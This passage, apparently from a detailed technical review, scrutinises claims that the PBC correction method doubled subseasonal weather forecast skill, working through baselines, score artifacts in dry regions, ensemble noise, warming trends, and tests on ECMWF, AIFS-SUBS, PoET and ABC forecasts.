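For precipitation, PBC tripled raw ECMWF's score of 0.023 to about 0.07. Debiased ECMWF scored near zero, so the routine correction made the precipitation forecasts worse. Raw ECMWF is therefore the harder baseline to beat for precipitation, although debiased ECMWF is much harder to beat for the other two variables.

Part of the reason may be how the score treats dry places. Guan and colleagues count a week as below a limit only if its precipitation is strictly less than that limit. Where more than a fifth of past weeks were completely dry, the lowest limit is zero, so no week can fall below it and the lowest category never occurs. Raw ECMWF gives that category a probability of zero, because no ensemble member can fall below zero either. Climatology still gives it 20%, which lowers climatology's score every week.

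This advantage can be large. A forecast that accounts for which limits are zero and otherwise repeats climatology scores about 0.06 where only the lowest limit is zero, 0.33 where the lowest two are, and 0.78 where the lowest three are. The researchers exclude a cell only when all four limits are zero. If 3% of the scored land had three limits at zero, that alone would give raw ECMWF a global score of about 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the test.

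Debiased ECMWF can lose this advantage. If a model produces light rain too often, its hindcast limits are slightly above zero, and debiasing then restores a probability of about 20% for a category that can't occur. PBC would avoid this error because both of its corrections use the observed limits for ECMWF's precipitation.

The size of the effect depends on how many cells have limits at zero, which anyone could count in ERA5. A better baseline for precipitation would give each category its past frequency at that place, including zero where the category can't occur. Until someone compares the forecasts with that baseline, the precipitation score of about 0.07 is weaker evidence of skill than the same score would be for temperature or pressure.

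### Grid cells, regions and seasons

The "targets" in the manuscript's abstract are grid cells, and the percentages there are the upper ends of the ranges in the table. For each cell, the researchers pooled the errors over all 939 dates and compared the two scores.

A cell counts as improved however small its gain. Neighbouring cells tend to have the same weather, so their gains are not independent confirmations. Counting cells also gives the polar regions too much weight, because half of the cells on this grid lie poleward of 45° latitude but cover only 29% of the Earth's surface. For precipitation, the 98% is measured against the weaker of the two baselines. Still, the shares of improved cells make it unlikely that a few favourable regions produced the whole global gain.

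PBC also improved on both raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts in every season. The researchers report gains by world region as well, but their regional chart separately marks gains that are significant against only one of the two baselines, which suggests that the regional results are somewhat less uniform.

Guan and colleagues mapped the average error, or bias, in each quintile. They report that PBC reduced this bias more than routine debiasing did for precipitation and temperature. For pressure, they report that PBC substantially reduced ECMWF's bias, but they do not compare that reduction with debiasing's. Pressure also had the smallest percentage gains, which would make sense if routine debiasing had already removed most of its average error.

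### Whether PBC was the first to beat climatology

The nine-year test is further evidence against Winn's statement that PBC's forecasts were the first to beat climatology. ECMWF's forecasts beat it for all three variables before PBC corrected them. Debiased ECMWF scored well above zero for temperature and pressure at both lead times, and even raw ECMWF scored above zero for precipitation, subject to the reservation about dry places.

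The claim may come from the April manuscript, where the researchers write that operational ensembles "routinely underperform the climatological average" at subseasonal lead times, especially outside the tropics. That is true of many models and regions, but not of ECMWF's debiased global scores in the same manuscript.

PBC clearly beat climatology on all six combinations of variable and lead time. Raw ECMWF failed to beat climatology on temperature and pressure, and debiased ECMWF had almost no skill for precipitation. The test stops at day 32, so it can't support claims about the whole period from two to six weeks.

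### The comparison with FuXi-S2S

FuXi-S2S is an AI subseasonal forecasting model that, according to its developers, outperformed ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. Guan and colleagues compared it with ECMWF forecasts corrected with PBC for 2017–2021. PBC scored higher for every variable and lead time, and in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure.

The two sets of forecasts mostly covered different dates. PBC had 522 target dates, all Mondays and Fridays. FuXi-S2S had 514, on weekdays that changed from year to year, such as Tuesdays and Fridays in 2017 and Wednesdays and Saturdays in 2018. The sets share only about 68 dates, namely the Fridays of 2017 and about eight weeks at the start of 2020. The researchers used all the dates in the comparison, not just the shared ones.

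The difference in dates probably has little effect on the averages. The dates are at most a few days apart, so the target weeks overlap, and both sets cover the same five years and all seasons. However, the different dates make a paired test impossible, so the researchers had to estimate the uncertainty of each score separately.

A more important difference is that only ECMWF's forecasts received PBC. The researchers gave FuXi-S2S the simpler correction, with quintile limits from its own hindcasts for 2002–2016. The network had trained on those years, and an AI model can make different errors on weather it has already learned from, so these limits may not suit its later forecasts. The observed limits, by contrast, came from the 20 years before each date. The comparison therefore supports the claim that ECMWF with PBC beats FuXi-S2S with ordinary debiasing, but it doesn't establish which underlying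 model is better.

### How much of the gain could be sampling noise

PBC could gain points by reducing the loss of skill from having a limited number of ensemble members. For a week in which nothing is predictable, this loss can be calculated as 1/M for M members.

Suppose each of M members is in effect a random draw from climatology. At a given quintile limit, each member has a probability p of falling below it, where p is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The share of members below the limit, F, then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/M. The outcome O is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it also has an average of p, and its variance is p(1 − p). The members contain no information about the outcome, so the two variances add up:

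average of (F − O)² = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/M = p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/M)

Climatology always forecasts exactly p, and its average error is p(1 − p). The ensemble's error is larger by the factor 1 + 1/M at every limit, and therefore in total:

expected RPSS = 1 − (1 + 1/M) = −1/M

This gives about −0.020 for 51 members and −0.010 for 101. ECMWF's change to the larger ensemble affected target dates from mid-July 2023, so about five sixths of the 939 dates have 51 members, and the average over the test is about −0.018.

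An ensemble with some skill loses slightly less than one with none. If its probabilities are reliable and it would score S with unlimited members, it loses (1 − S)/M with M members. For S = 0.10, the average loss over the test is about 0.016.

PBC's gains over debiased ECMWF, about 0.02 for pressure and 0.026 for temperature, are larger than this loss. PBC thus added at least as much skill as ECMWF could have gained from an unlimited number of members, and it takes little computation. But because the gains and the loss are similar in size, PBC may have mainly removed noise, in which case it would add less to the larger ensemble that ECMWF runs now.

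It probably didn't. PBC can't tell which part of an ensemble's departure from climatology is noise, so it can only reduce the whole departure, as Persistence++ does when it gives the model a weight below 1. This also removes some of the real signal. For a reliable ensemble that loses n to noise, the best possible weight recovers only

n² ÷ (S + n)

With 51 members and S = 0.10, n is about 0.018 and the recovered part is 0.003, about a tenth of the temperature gain.

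The recovered part is larger if skill varies by location, because the regression can give the ensemble no weight where it has no skill. If half of all cells had no predictability and the other half had S = 0.20, the best weights would recover about 0.010, which is two fifths of the temperature gain and about half of the pressure gain. PBC would recover less, since half of its forecast comes from Debias++, which does not reduce these departures. For precipitation, the gain over debiased ECMWF is several times the entire noise loss.

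Some researchers avoid the problem with a "fair" RPSS, which corrects for the score a small ensemble is expected to lose. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) used it in *S2S-JEPA* to compare their new AI model with ECMWF's ensemble, because their model had 50 members and ECMWF's had 101. The adjustment in its current form doesn't suit PBC, because PBC's probabilities are no longer shares of ensemble members. A simpler check would be to compare PBC's gains before and after ECMWF enlarged its ensemble. If an important part of the gains came from reducing noise, they should be smaller after the change.

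### How much of the skill is the warming trend

A temperature forecast can gain skill just by including the warming trend, because the midpoint of the 20-year baseline lies about ten years before the forecast. If a region is warming by 0.3 °C per decade, a typical week is now about 0.3 °C warmer than the baseline average.

The size of this effect depends on how much temperatures vary. In a place where weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C, which is more typical of the tropics, a shift of 0.3 °C raises the frequency of the warmest quintile from 20% to 29% and lowers that of the coldest to 13%. Someone who forecast these same percentages every week would have an RPSS of about 0.05. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, more typical of land at middle latitudes, the frequencies change only to 23% and 17%, and the same strategy scores about 0.006. (Both calculations assume normally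 distributed temperatures.)

*Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) demonstrated this effect in artificial forecasts, for which the true skill was known. Measured skill rose with the trend's share of the variation, even when the forecasts reproduced the trend imperfectly. The same effect appeared in ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble, most strongly in the tropics. ECMWF's temperature forecasts also score best there, and warming may be part of the reason.

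Cheng, Albers and colleagues, in *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, examined forecasts for North America from 2017 to 2022. One of these forecasts was just the average temperature of the last ten years. Any skill that a weather model shares with it probably comes from the trend. The weather models did better on warm events than on cold ones, as expected if warming contributed to their scores. Cheng and colleagues also found that a fixed 30-year baseline could inflate skill, and that moving the baseline forward each year reduces the problem but leaves some of the trend in place. PBC's tests use this kind of moving baseline.

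So part of the temperature score of 0.10 to 0.13 almost certainly comes from warming. The gain over debiased ECMWF doesn't necessarily come from warming, because debiased ECMWF's score uses the same baseline. As the climate warms, its forecasts become warmer compared with its hindcasts, which raises its score too. The trend can add to PBC's advantage only where ECMWF's model fails to reproduce it.

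There is some evidence that it does fail. *Introducing long‐term trends into subseasonal temperature forecasts through trend‐aware postprocessing* compared 20 years of ECMWF forecasts with observed temperatures in Australia. The raw forecasts reproduced the observed trends in many regions in week 1 but not in week 4.

PBC can restore a missing trend because both its corrections adjust the model's probabilities to the frequencies observed in past years. If debiased ECMWF captured half of the 0.3 °C shift in the tropical example, it would already have about three quarters of the 0.05. Restoring the other half of the shift would add about 0.012, a little under half of PBC's average temperature gain. At middle latitudes, restoring the same half would add less than 0.002.

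The objection is much weaker for pressure and precipitation. Dong and Mengaldo remove a linear trend from temperature before they set the quintile limits, separately for the forecasts and the observations, so that "the warming trend does not count as skill". In their main results, they do not remove the trends in pressure and precipitation, because these are relatively weak. PBC's gains for pressure must therefore come mostly from something other than the trend.

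Whether skill from the warming trend should count depends on how the forecast is used. A power company that plans from its experience of the last 20 years benefits from a forecast that allows for warming, but it could get the same benefit from a table of recent temperatures, without a weather model or a correction. Guan and colleagues do not include a trend-only forecast among their baselines. Adding one, or removing the trend as Dong and Mengaldo do, would separate the skill that comes from the trend from the rest.

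### Design choices and the test years

Daily retraining keeps later weather from affecting the biases and weights that PBC estimates, but later weather could still have influenced the features that the researchers set by hand, such as the three possible windows and the two lagged weeks. Guan and colleagues do not report which years they used to choose these.

The clearest case is the choice of limits in Persistence++, which uses the observed limits for ECMWF's precipitation but not for its temperature or pressure. The researchers don't explain the difference. The nine-year scores favour this choice, since debiasing helps temperature and pressure but harms precipitation. The researchers may have chosen after seeing those scores, or they could have found the same pattern in hindcasts for earlier years, which would raise no concern. For their competition entry, by contrast, they explain that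 they chose how to combine the forecasts by comparing scores from 2024, before the competition began.

Using the test years to choose between two options would probably inflate the results only a little. If two versions of Persistence++ were equally good, and the difference between their nine-year scores had a standard error of 0.003, reporting the higher score would raise the published result by about 0.001 on average. It would take many such choices to produce a gain of 0.02.

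PBC takes its basic structure from ABC, which Mouatadid and colleagues posted in 2022, so the weather of 2023 and 2024, the last part of the test, can't have influenced the features that the two methods share. A table of PBC's gains for each year would therefore be useful. If the gains in 2023 and 2024 were much smaller than before, tuning would be one possible reason, and the larger ensemble another.

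## Tests on AI models and where the doubled skill comes from

The claim that PBC doubled forecast skill comes from a test on AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model. Guan and colleagues corrected its forecasts for 179 dates in 2025, and the mean RPSS across the three variables and two lead times rose from about 0.03 to about 0.06. This gain is slightly smaller than PBC's average gain over debiased ECMWF, but it doubled the score because AIFS-SUBS started from a lower one.

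### What a doubled score means

The correction reduced AIFS-SUBS's squared probability error from about 97% of climatology's to about 94%. As an illustration, a forecast that gives the five quintiles 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26% scores about 0.03 if those probabilities are right. A reliable forecast's score grows with the square of its departures from 20%, so doubling the score requires departures about 1.4 times as large, which gives probabilities of about 11.5, 16, 20, 24 and 28.5%.

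In everyday use, "accuracy" means how often a forecast is right. The most likely category would be correct 20% of the time with climatology, 26% with the weaker forecast and 28.5% with the stronger one. By that measure, doubling the skill score makes the forecast about a tenth more accurate.

Real skill varies more from week to week than this. A model could also average 0.06 by scoring 0.30 in one week out of five and zero in the others. That would suit a user who can identify the good weeks in advance, but users can't tell from a yearly average whether skill is steady or concentrated in a few weeks.

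### Which baseline makes the claim true

Winn said the doubling applied to "a gold-standard forecasting model". The claim doesn't hold for ECMWF's dynamical model, which is the one Guan and colleagues call "gold standard". PBC tripled raw ECMWF's precipitation score, but the raw temperature and pressure scores were negative, so their improvement can't be expressed as a multiple. Compared with debiased ECMWF, PBC raised the average of the six scores for 2016–2024 from about 0.057 to 0.097, a gain of roughly 70%. More than half of that gain came from precipitation, where dry places may distort the score. For temperature and pressure alone, the gain was about 30%.

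The researchers' competition team, MicroEnsemble, makes a different doubling claim on its web page, where it says that its winning entry, MicroDuet, has twice the skill of debiased ECMWF. Winn may have meant this claim, since the sentence about doubling in the MIT announcement also mentions the competition win. But MicroDuet also contains PoET, the neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble, so its score can't be attributed to PBC alone. MicroDuet doesn't use AIFS-SUBS, so the doubling in the manuscript's abstract and the competition win come from different systems.

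Ellyn Lapointe wrote in Gizmodo that PBC had doubled the accuracy of "the AI system". She had the right model, but "accuracy" is the wrong word for a skill score. Voss (2026) was less careful in *Weather Forecast Accuracy Doubled by Microsoft PBC*, which gave no baseline for the doubling and called the range "mid-range", a term close to "medium range", which forecasters use for the period up to about two weeks. A reader could easily conclude that PBC had doubled the accuracy of the ordinary forecast for next week.

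Lapointe also quoted Judah Cohen as saying "we can take an unskillful model and make it skillful". This is true of ECMWF's raw temperature and pressure forecasts, but not of AIFS-SUBS, which already beat climatology on average before PBC corrected it.

The researchers had made a similar claim about ABC, PBC's forerunner, writing in the blog post *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that it "doubles or triples" the skill of the main US and European dynamical models. Those multiples are not comparable with PBC's, because ABC corrected single values, such as a temperature, and was tested only on the contiguous United States.

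### Why errors build up in AIFS-SUBS

AIFS-SUBS builds each day's forecast on the last, so an error on one day carries into every later day. Some error growth is unavoidable because the atmosphere is chaotic, and the members of a good ensemble should drift apart. Systematic errors are a separate problem because they push all the members in the same direction.

Suppose the network makes a region too cold by a small amount b each day, and a fraction a of any existing error survives until the next day. After n days, the bias is

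b × (1 − aⁿ) ÷ (1 − a)

With b = 0.02 °C and a = 0.95, the bias is 0.06 °C after three days, 0.27 °C in the middle of week 3 and 0.31 °C in the middle of week 4. (These values are invented, but they show how an error can be hard to notice at first and still affect the later forecast.)

The three-day figure matters because three days was the longest forecast Schloer and colleagues used to train the network. They trained it first on one-day forecasts and then, more briefly, on three-day ones. Training on longer forecasts did not improve its scores. Training over many steps also takes a lot of computing power and is unstable, because the calculated adjustments to the network's weights tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Most of the information in the starting state disappears within two to three weeks, so a network training on later weeks would be trained mainly on noise.

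AIFS-SUBS takes daily steps to limit the errors. ECMWF's medium-range AI model, on which AIFS-SUBS is based, takes six-hour steps and would need 168 of them to reach day 42. When Schloer and colleagues ran a version of that model to weeks 3 and 4, it developed strong biases, which they attribute to its finer grid and shorter steps. With daily steps, however, AIFS-SUBS uses the state of the atmosphere at only one time of day, so it can't represent the daily cycle of heating and cooling. It also has no ocean or sea-ice component, although much of the predictability at this range comes from slow changes there.

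AIFS-SUBS's training score improved when its members behaved like samples from the real range of outcomes. This encourages realistic probabilities, but only for one to three days ahead. PBC learns directly from what happened in weeks 3 and 4, so it can correct overconfidence that appears only at those ranges. Schloer and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast global AI models with methods that optimise one target, such as quintile probabilities at week 4.

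### How AIFS-SUBS compares with the dynamical model

Schloer and colleagues kept the years 2007–2011 out of the training data and used them to compare AIFS-SUBS with the IFS, ECMWF's dynamical model. They started ten-member forecasts on five dates a month, 300 in all. They measured average errors separately and scored skill after subtracting each model's own average climate.

AIFS-SUBS had smaller average errors than the IFS for most variables, especially in the tropics. Sea-level pressure in the tropics was an exception, with errors similar to the IFS's beyond week 3. The two models had about equal skill from week 3 onward in the Northern Hemisphere and in weeks 3 and 4 in the tropics. In weeks 5 and 6, AIFS-SUBS was notably less skillful for surface temperature in the tropics. This may be partly because AIFS-SUBS has no ocean. Schloer and colleagues expect that adding one would help most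 in the tropics and over land.

The AI model did better than the IFS on some of the slower events that make subseasonal weather predictable. It forecast the cloud and rain of the Madden–Julian Oscillation with useful skill for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. In forecasts that started on 13 January 2009, half of its members predicted that month's sudden stratospheric warming, and no IFS member did. Schloer and colleagues treat these gains with caution because five years contain few such events and the network had trained on the years before and after those five.

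The version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 had a slightly higher average RPSS than the IFS in real-time forecasts over the first six months of the AI Weather Quest. The low score of AIFS-SUBS in the PBC test therefore doesn't mean it is a poor model.

### The correction that AIFS-SUBS already had

Guan and colleagues measured the doubling in skill against debiased AIFS-SUBS forecasts, which is a more demanding test than a comparison with raw forecasts. They took the quintile limits from the AI model's own hindcasts, which removes most of the average drift, as routine debiasing does for ECMWF's dynamical ensemble.

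But the limits were fairly noisy, because they came from 200 hindcast values for a single calendar date, compared with 1,980 for debiased ECMWF. For its own competition entry with AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF pooled hindcasts from five neighbouring dates, which gave it 1,000. If the values are independent and nothing is predictable, noise in the limits lowers RPSS by about one divided by the number of values, or 0.005 with 200 values and 0.001 with 1,000. This is in addition to the loss from having a limited number of ensemble members.

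Pooling five dates might have raised the starting score from 0.030 to about 0.034. PBC's score would probably have changed less, because Debias++ doesn't use these limits. If PBC's score had stayed at 0.06, the ratio of the two scores would have been about 1.8 instead of 2.

AIFS-SUBS had also trained on 15 of the 20 hindcast years. If a network makes smaller errors on weather it was trained on, PBC will rely too heavily on the network's new forecasts. The effect is probably small at this range, since training on forecasts of one to three days gives the network little chance to memorise what happened three weeks later. It would also tend to reduce PBC's gain.

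The version in the test was trained only on ERA5. The version that ECMWF now runs experimentally in real time was also trained on the operational analyses, which are ECMWF's current best estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Its errors may differ, so adding PBC to it would require hindcasts from that version. ECMWF has published the model's weights, so outside groups could produce these hindcasts.

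### The results for 2025

Guan and colleagues ran a 100-member forecast for every odd-numbered date in 2025 except the 31st of any month, 179 in total. Most consecutive forecasts are two days apart, so the weeks they cover overlap by five days. Together, the 179 forecasts cover only about 52 separate weeks.

The year was not in AIFS-SUBS's training data, which ended in 2024. It was also partly new to PBC's designers, who had the method running in ECMWF's competition by the autumn. Hindsight is therefore less of a concern than in the tests on earlier years.

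In the April version of the manuscript, Guan and colleagues reported that PBC tripled the AI model's score for temperature in week 4 and precipitation in week 3, and doubled it for pressure in week 4. They gave no multiples for the other three combinations of variable and week. The average of all six is a better summary because it doesn't depend on choosing the most striking results.

The precipitation result has the same caveat as the one for debiased ECMWF. AIFS-SUBS's rainfall probabilities also rely on hindcast limits, so they may include categories that can't occur in dry places. Schloer and colleagues caution that very low normal rainfall can inflate relative skill in some of the regions where AIFS-SUBS beat the IFS.

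Guan and colleagues call the corrected AIFS-SUBS a new state of the art for purely AI-based subseasonal forecasting. This is plausible, since AIFS-SUBS had the best average score of the purely AI models that Schloer and colleagues compared in the competition. But Guan and colleagues list no other AI model among their baselines for the 179 dates. They also didn't score the debiased ECMWF dynamical model on those dates, so it is unclear whether the corrected AI model would have beaten it.

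### PoET, a neural network that corrects the ensemble

PoET stands for Post-processing Ensembles with Transformers. Jonathan Weyn, one of PBC's co-authors, helped develop it for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Like PBC, it tries to correct errors in a finished ensemble, but it changes the members themselves and returns a new ensemble of the same size.

The network compresses the weather map into a coarser summary and then rebuilds it in full detail, so its correction at one place can depend on conditions elsewhere. It also compares the members with one another. If they are too similar, it can move them apart, which a constant shift such as ABC's cannot do. PBC gets both kinds of information only through the probabilities at a single grid cell.

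To adapt PoET to weeks 3 and 4, Guan and colleagues gave it weekly averages instead of the weather at a particular hour. They added all the variables in an international archive of subseasonal forecasts, along with 36 fixed maps of features such as elevation, soil and vegetation, and enlarged the network to about 27 million parameters. One version predicts temperature, pressure and several other variables together. They used a separate version to predict only precipitation because it did better on the validation data.

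The researchers trained PoET on ECMWF hindcasts for 2004–2022, used hindcasts for 2023 to choose between versions, and tested it on forecasts from 2024. The hindcasts all came from the model that ECMWF was running in 2024, so the network learned the errors of roughly the same system whose forecasts it later corrected.

PBC improved PoET's forecasts for every variable at both lead times. The percentages in this table are from the April version of the manuscript. The absolute gains are based on the assumption that the larger percentages belong to the lower starting scores.

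| Variable | PoET's RPSS | PBC's gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.03–0.04 | 70–96% | About 0.03 |
| Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–24% | 0.015–0.02 |
| Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% | About 0.01 |

The precipitation result is in one respect better evidence than the gain over debiased ECMWF. PoET's probabilities use the observed limits, as PBC's do here. As long as PoET never produces negative rainfall, it already gives zero probability to the lowest category wherever that category can't occur. PBC can't improve on that, so the 0.03 gain must come from elsewhere.

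Temperature had the smallest gain, but PoET's starting score was unusually high, about twice debiased ECMWF's average for 2016–2024. The test year probably explains part of that difference, because 2024 was the warmest year on record at the time. Where weekly temperatures in 2024 averaged half a standard deviation above the 20-year baseline, forecasting the same warm-leaning probabilities every week would have scored about 0.13.

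### Why the percentages differ so much

The percentage gains on PoET range from 5% to 96%, a factor of about 19, but the largest absolute gain is only about three times the smallest. Most of the spread in percentages comes from differences in the starting scores, which were lowest for precipitation and highest for temperature.

Differences in the models' starting scores also explain why PBC doubled the skill of AIFS-SUBS but not of the other models. The scores are averages over the six combinations of variable and lead time. The averages for debiased ECMWF and PoET are estimates from the ranges Guan and colleagues report.

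| Starting forecast | Test years | Before PBC | After PBC | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| PoET | 2024 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

PBC added the most to debiased ECMWF, although the ratio there is lower than for AIFS-SUBS. It added the least to PoET, perhaps because PoET had already removed some of the errors that PBC corrects. The rows cover different years, so small differences may reflect the weather in those years. The rows don't show that PBC works best on AI models.

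### What a single test year can show

Because PBC and the model it corrects are scored on the same weeks, the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone. The ratio is less stable. With the same gain of 0.03, PBC would have multiplied the skill of AIFS-SUBS by 2.5 if 2025 had been a slightly harder year and AIFS-SUBS had scored 0.02. If AIFS-SUBS had scored 0.04, the factor would have been 1.75, which is short of doubling.

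PBC's gain can also vary between years, and resampling the weeks of a single year can't show by how much. If the true gain typically varied by 0.01 from one year to the next, the gain of 0.03 on PoET's precipitation forecasts would still be convincing, but the gain of 0.01 on its temperature forecasts could disappear in another year.

A longer test of PoET would be difficult with the current version, which trained on nearly all of the earlier years in its hindcasts. Guan and colleagues tested PBC on AIFS-SUBS only for 2025. AIFS-SUBS did not train on the years 2007 to 2011, which include an El Niño, a strong La Niña and several sudden stratospheric warmings. Running the same test on those five years would require new hindcasts, but it would be a much better check on whether the doubling of skill is typical.

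## Evidence for shorter ranges and for weeks five and six

The announcements present PBC as an improvement for forecasts two to six weeks ahead (days 15–42), but the tests cover only half of those days. In the revised manuscript, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), every PBC score is for week 3 or week 4 (days 19–32), including the scores for extreme weather and those from the competition.

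Guan and colleagues chose these two weeks to match the rules of the AI Weather Quest. The method doesn't require them, since lead time is one of its settings. ECMWF's dynamical forecasts reach week 6, so the researchers could probably score PBC at other ranges without running the weather model again.

*MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window* (Sinclair, 2026) reposts a longer extract of Winn's article, in which Winn credits the doubling of skill to MicroDuet, the winning competition entry. The competition scores only weeks 3 and 4, so this claim is also unsupported for weeks 5 and 6.

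News outlets described the forecast range differently. According to MIT News' summary of *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*, Ken Mahan of the Boston Globe wrote of better predictions "anywhere from two weeks to over a month away", which is close to what the researchers tested. The "reliable six-week forecast" in Paul's headline extends ten days past the last day with a score. The CBS News headline *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks in advance* has the same problem and another, because "up to" also covers tomorrow and next week.

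### Ranges under two weeks

Neither the manuscript nor the May conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, contains a PBC result for forecasts under two weeks. Judah Cohen told Winn that PBC does better on time-averaged forecasts "for this range", meaning two to six weeks. The researchers' published tests therefore don't support a claim that PBC improves next week's forecast.

The researchers also give little reason to expect a large gain at shorter ranges. They write that ensembles are "routinely skillful at shorter lead times (out to 15 days)" and present PBC as a remedy for the loss of skill after that.

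The manuscript mentions one improvement in the first two weeks, but it came from PoET, the neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble. Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues introduced PoET in 2024 to correct medium-range forecasts, which extend to about two weeks ahead. Guan and colleagues write that PoET significantly improved ECMWF's forecasts at that range and did better than several other corrections. One of these was the member-by-member method that Belgium's Royal Meteorological Institute uses daily, which shifts each ensemble member and rescales its distance from the ensemble's average. Another fits a probability curve to the ensemble, and two more are neural networks.

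This result can't be credited to PBC because the medium-range tests did not use it, although Weyn helped develop both PoET and PBC and MicroDuet uses both. The tests also used the original PoET, not the enlarged version that PBC later corrected.

PoET's success shows that a correction can remove some errors in ECMWF's medium-range forecasts, but not that PBC could remove them. In the first two weeks, many errors depend on the weather pattern of the day, such as the position of a storm. PoET can take the surrounding map into account, while PBC works on one grid cell at a time.

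PBC's regression also seems to suit longer ranges better. It uses observations from two past weeks, which began L + 6 and 2L + 5 days before the target week, where L is the day of the forecast on which the target week begins. For week 3, L is 19, so the two weeks began 25 and 43 days earlier. For a forecast of days 1–7, L is 1, so both would begin 7 days earlier. The regression would then use the same week twice, which does no harm but adds no information.

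### What the forerunner achieved in weeks 5 and 6

The best evidence for weeks 5 and 6 comes from ABC, the earlier method that corrects a single value such as a temperature. Mouatadid and colleagues tested it separately for weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6, using forecasts for the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021. Each range in this table covers both periods, and CFSv2 is the main US model.

| Model | Variable | Skill before correction | ABC's gain |
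|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Temperature | 0.18–0.25 | 60–90% |
| ECMWF | Precipitation | 0.11–0.15 | 40–69% |
| CFSv2 | Temperature | 0.08–0.17 | 109–289% |
| CFSv2 | Precipitation | 0.05–0.07 | 165–253% |

Each reported range of gains covers only two results, so ABC's gain over raw ECMWF in weeks 5–6 was at least 60% for temperature and at least 40% for precipitation. If the lower starting skill and the larger gain both belong to weeks 5–6, ABC raised ECMWF's temperature skill from 0.25 to 0.40 in weeks 3–4 and from 0.18 to 0.34 in weeks 5–6. In that case, the corrected temperature forecast for weeks 5–6 would have been more skillful than the raw one for weeks 3–4.

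Another comparison by Mouatadid and colleagues supports this reading. They also tried correcting the forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to past data, a neural network, and quantile mapping, which replaces a forecast value with the observed value of the same historical rank. ABC's temperature skill was 37% higher than the best of these three, which scored 0.25. That puts ABC at 0.34, the same value as in the calculation for weeks 5–6. If this reading is right, one of the other corrections had already achieved a little under half of the temperature gain by raising the skill from 0.18 to 0.25.

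ABC beat all three of these corrections for both variables in both periods. In weeks 5–6, the skill of ABC's forecasts also exceeded a chosen threshold over more of the country than that of the raw or debiased forecasts. Some of the other US and Canadian models in the study had no forecasts for weeks 5–6, so the evidence for that period covers fewer models.

Mouatadid and colleagues describe the skill of raw ECMWF and CFSv2 forecasts for weeks 1–2 as reasonably high throughout the country. The improvements they credit to ABC are for weeks 3–4 and 5–6.

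### Why ABC's percentages don't carry over to PBC

Mouatadid and colleagues measured skill by uncentered anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and its long-run average. If f is the forecast anomaly at a place and o the observed one, the score for one date is

skill = Σ(f × o) ÷ √(Σf² × Σo²)

where the sums run over all the places on the map. The score is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposites.

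"Uncentered" means that the calculation doesn't first subtract the map's average anomaly, so a model that is too cold everywhere scores lower. Suppose the observed anomalies at four places are 2, 1, 0 and 1 °C, and the forecast anomalies are 1, 0, −1 and 0 °C. The forecast has the right pattern but is 1 °C too cold, so it scores 0.58. Removing the bias raises the score to 1. Part of ABC's gain probably came from removing bias in this way. CFSv2 was on average 1.2 °C too cold over the eastern half of the country, and ABC reduced that error to 0.18 °C.

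However, correlation does not measure the size of the anomalies. A forecast of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 °C would also score 1 in this example, although its anomalies are half as large as the observed ones. An overconfident forecast can therefore have a good correlation and a negative RPSS.

The percentages aren't comparable even for a forecast with reliable probabilities. If the weather follows a normal distribution and r is the correlation between forecast and outcome, then for small values of r

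RPSS ≈ 0.57 × r²

Increasing r from 0.18 to 0.34, a gain of about 90%, would more than triple RPSS, from about 0.02 to 0.07. This conversion is only a rough guide to ABC, because ABC's score compares maps on one date, while the formula concerns many dates at one place. Still, it shows that a 90% gain in correlation is very different from a 90% gain in RPSS.

ABC's forecasts covered the contiguous United States, which has about 5% of the world's land and lies outside the tropics, so its results can't show how a correction performs in Kenya or Indonesia. ABC forecast two-week averages, which are easier to predict than the single weeks in PBC's tests because more of the day-to-day variation cancels out. Its weeks 5–6 are days 29–42 by the usual count, and the first four of those days fall within PBC's week 4.

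Mouatadid and colleagues also scored ABC's probabilities with two measures, including the Brier skill score for above-normal temperature or precipitation. ABC improved on raw ECMWF, quantile mapping and the fitted curve for both variables, at every range and in every season. This is the closest existing evidence to a test of PBC in weeks 5–6. It suggests that PBC would probably improve on raw ECMWF, at least in the United States, but how much it would add to debiased ECMWF is still unknown.

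### How a correction's value should change with range

As the forecast range grows, there is generally more accumulated bias to remove and less signal to preserve. This is an inference rather than a test result, but a simple calculation shows what to expect.

For a single forecast value, such as the week's average temperature, skill can be defined as the reduction in squared error compared with climatology. If the model captures a share s of the normal variation and has a bias B, and weekly temperatures have a standard deviation σ, then

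skill = s − (B/σ)²

The biases in this table come from the earlier example of a model that adds an error of 0.02 °C a day. The standard deviation is 1.5 °C, and the values of s are invented.

| Days | Bias (°C) | Skill with bias | Skill without bias (s) | Gain | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 | 0.13 | 0.692 | 0.70 | 0.008 | 1% |
| 12–18 | 0.21 | 0.280 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 7% |
| 19–25 | 0.27 | 0.117 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 28% |
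| 26–32 | 0.31 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 74% |
| 33–39 | 0.34 | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.050 | 170% |
| 40–46 | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.056 | 400% |

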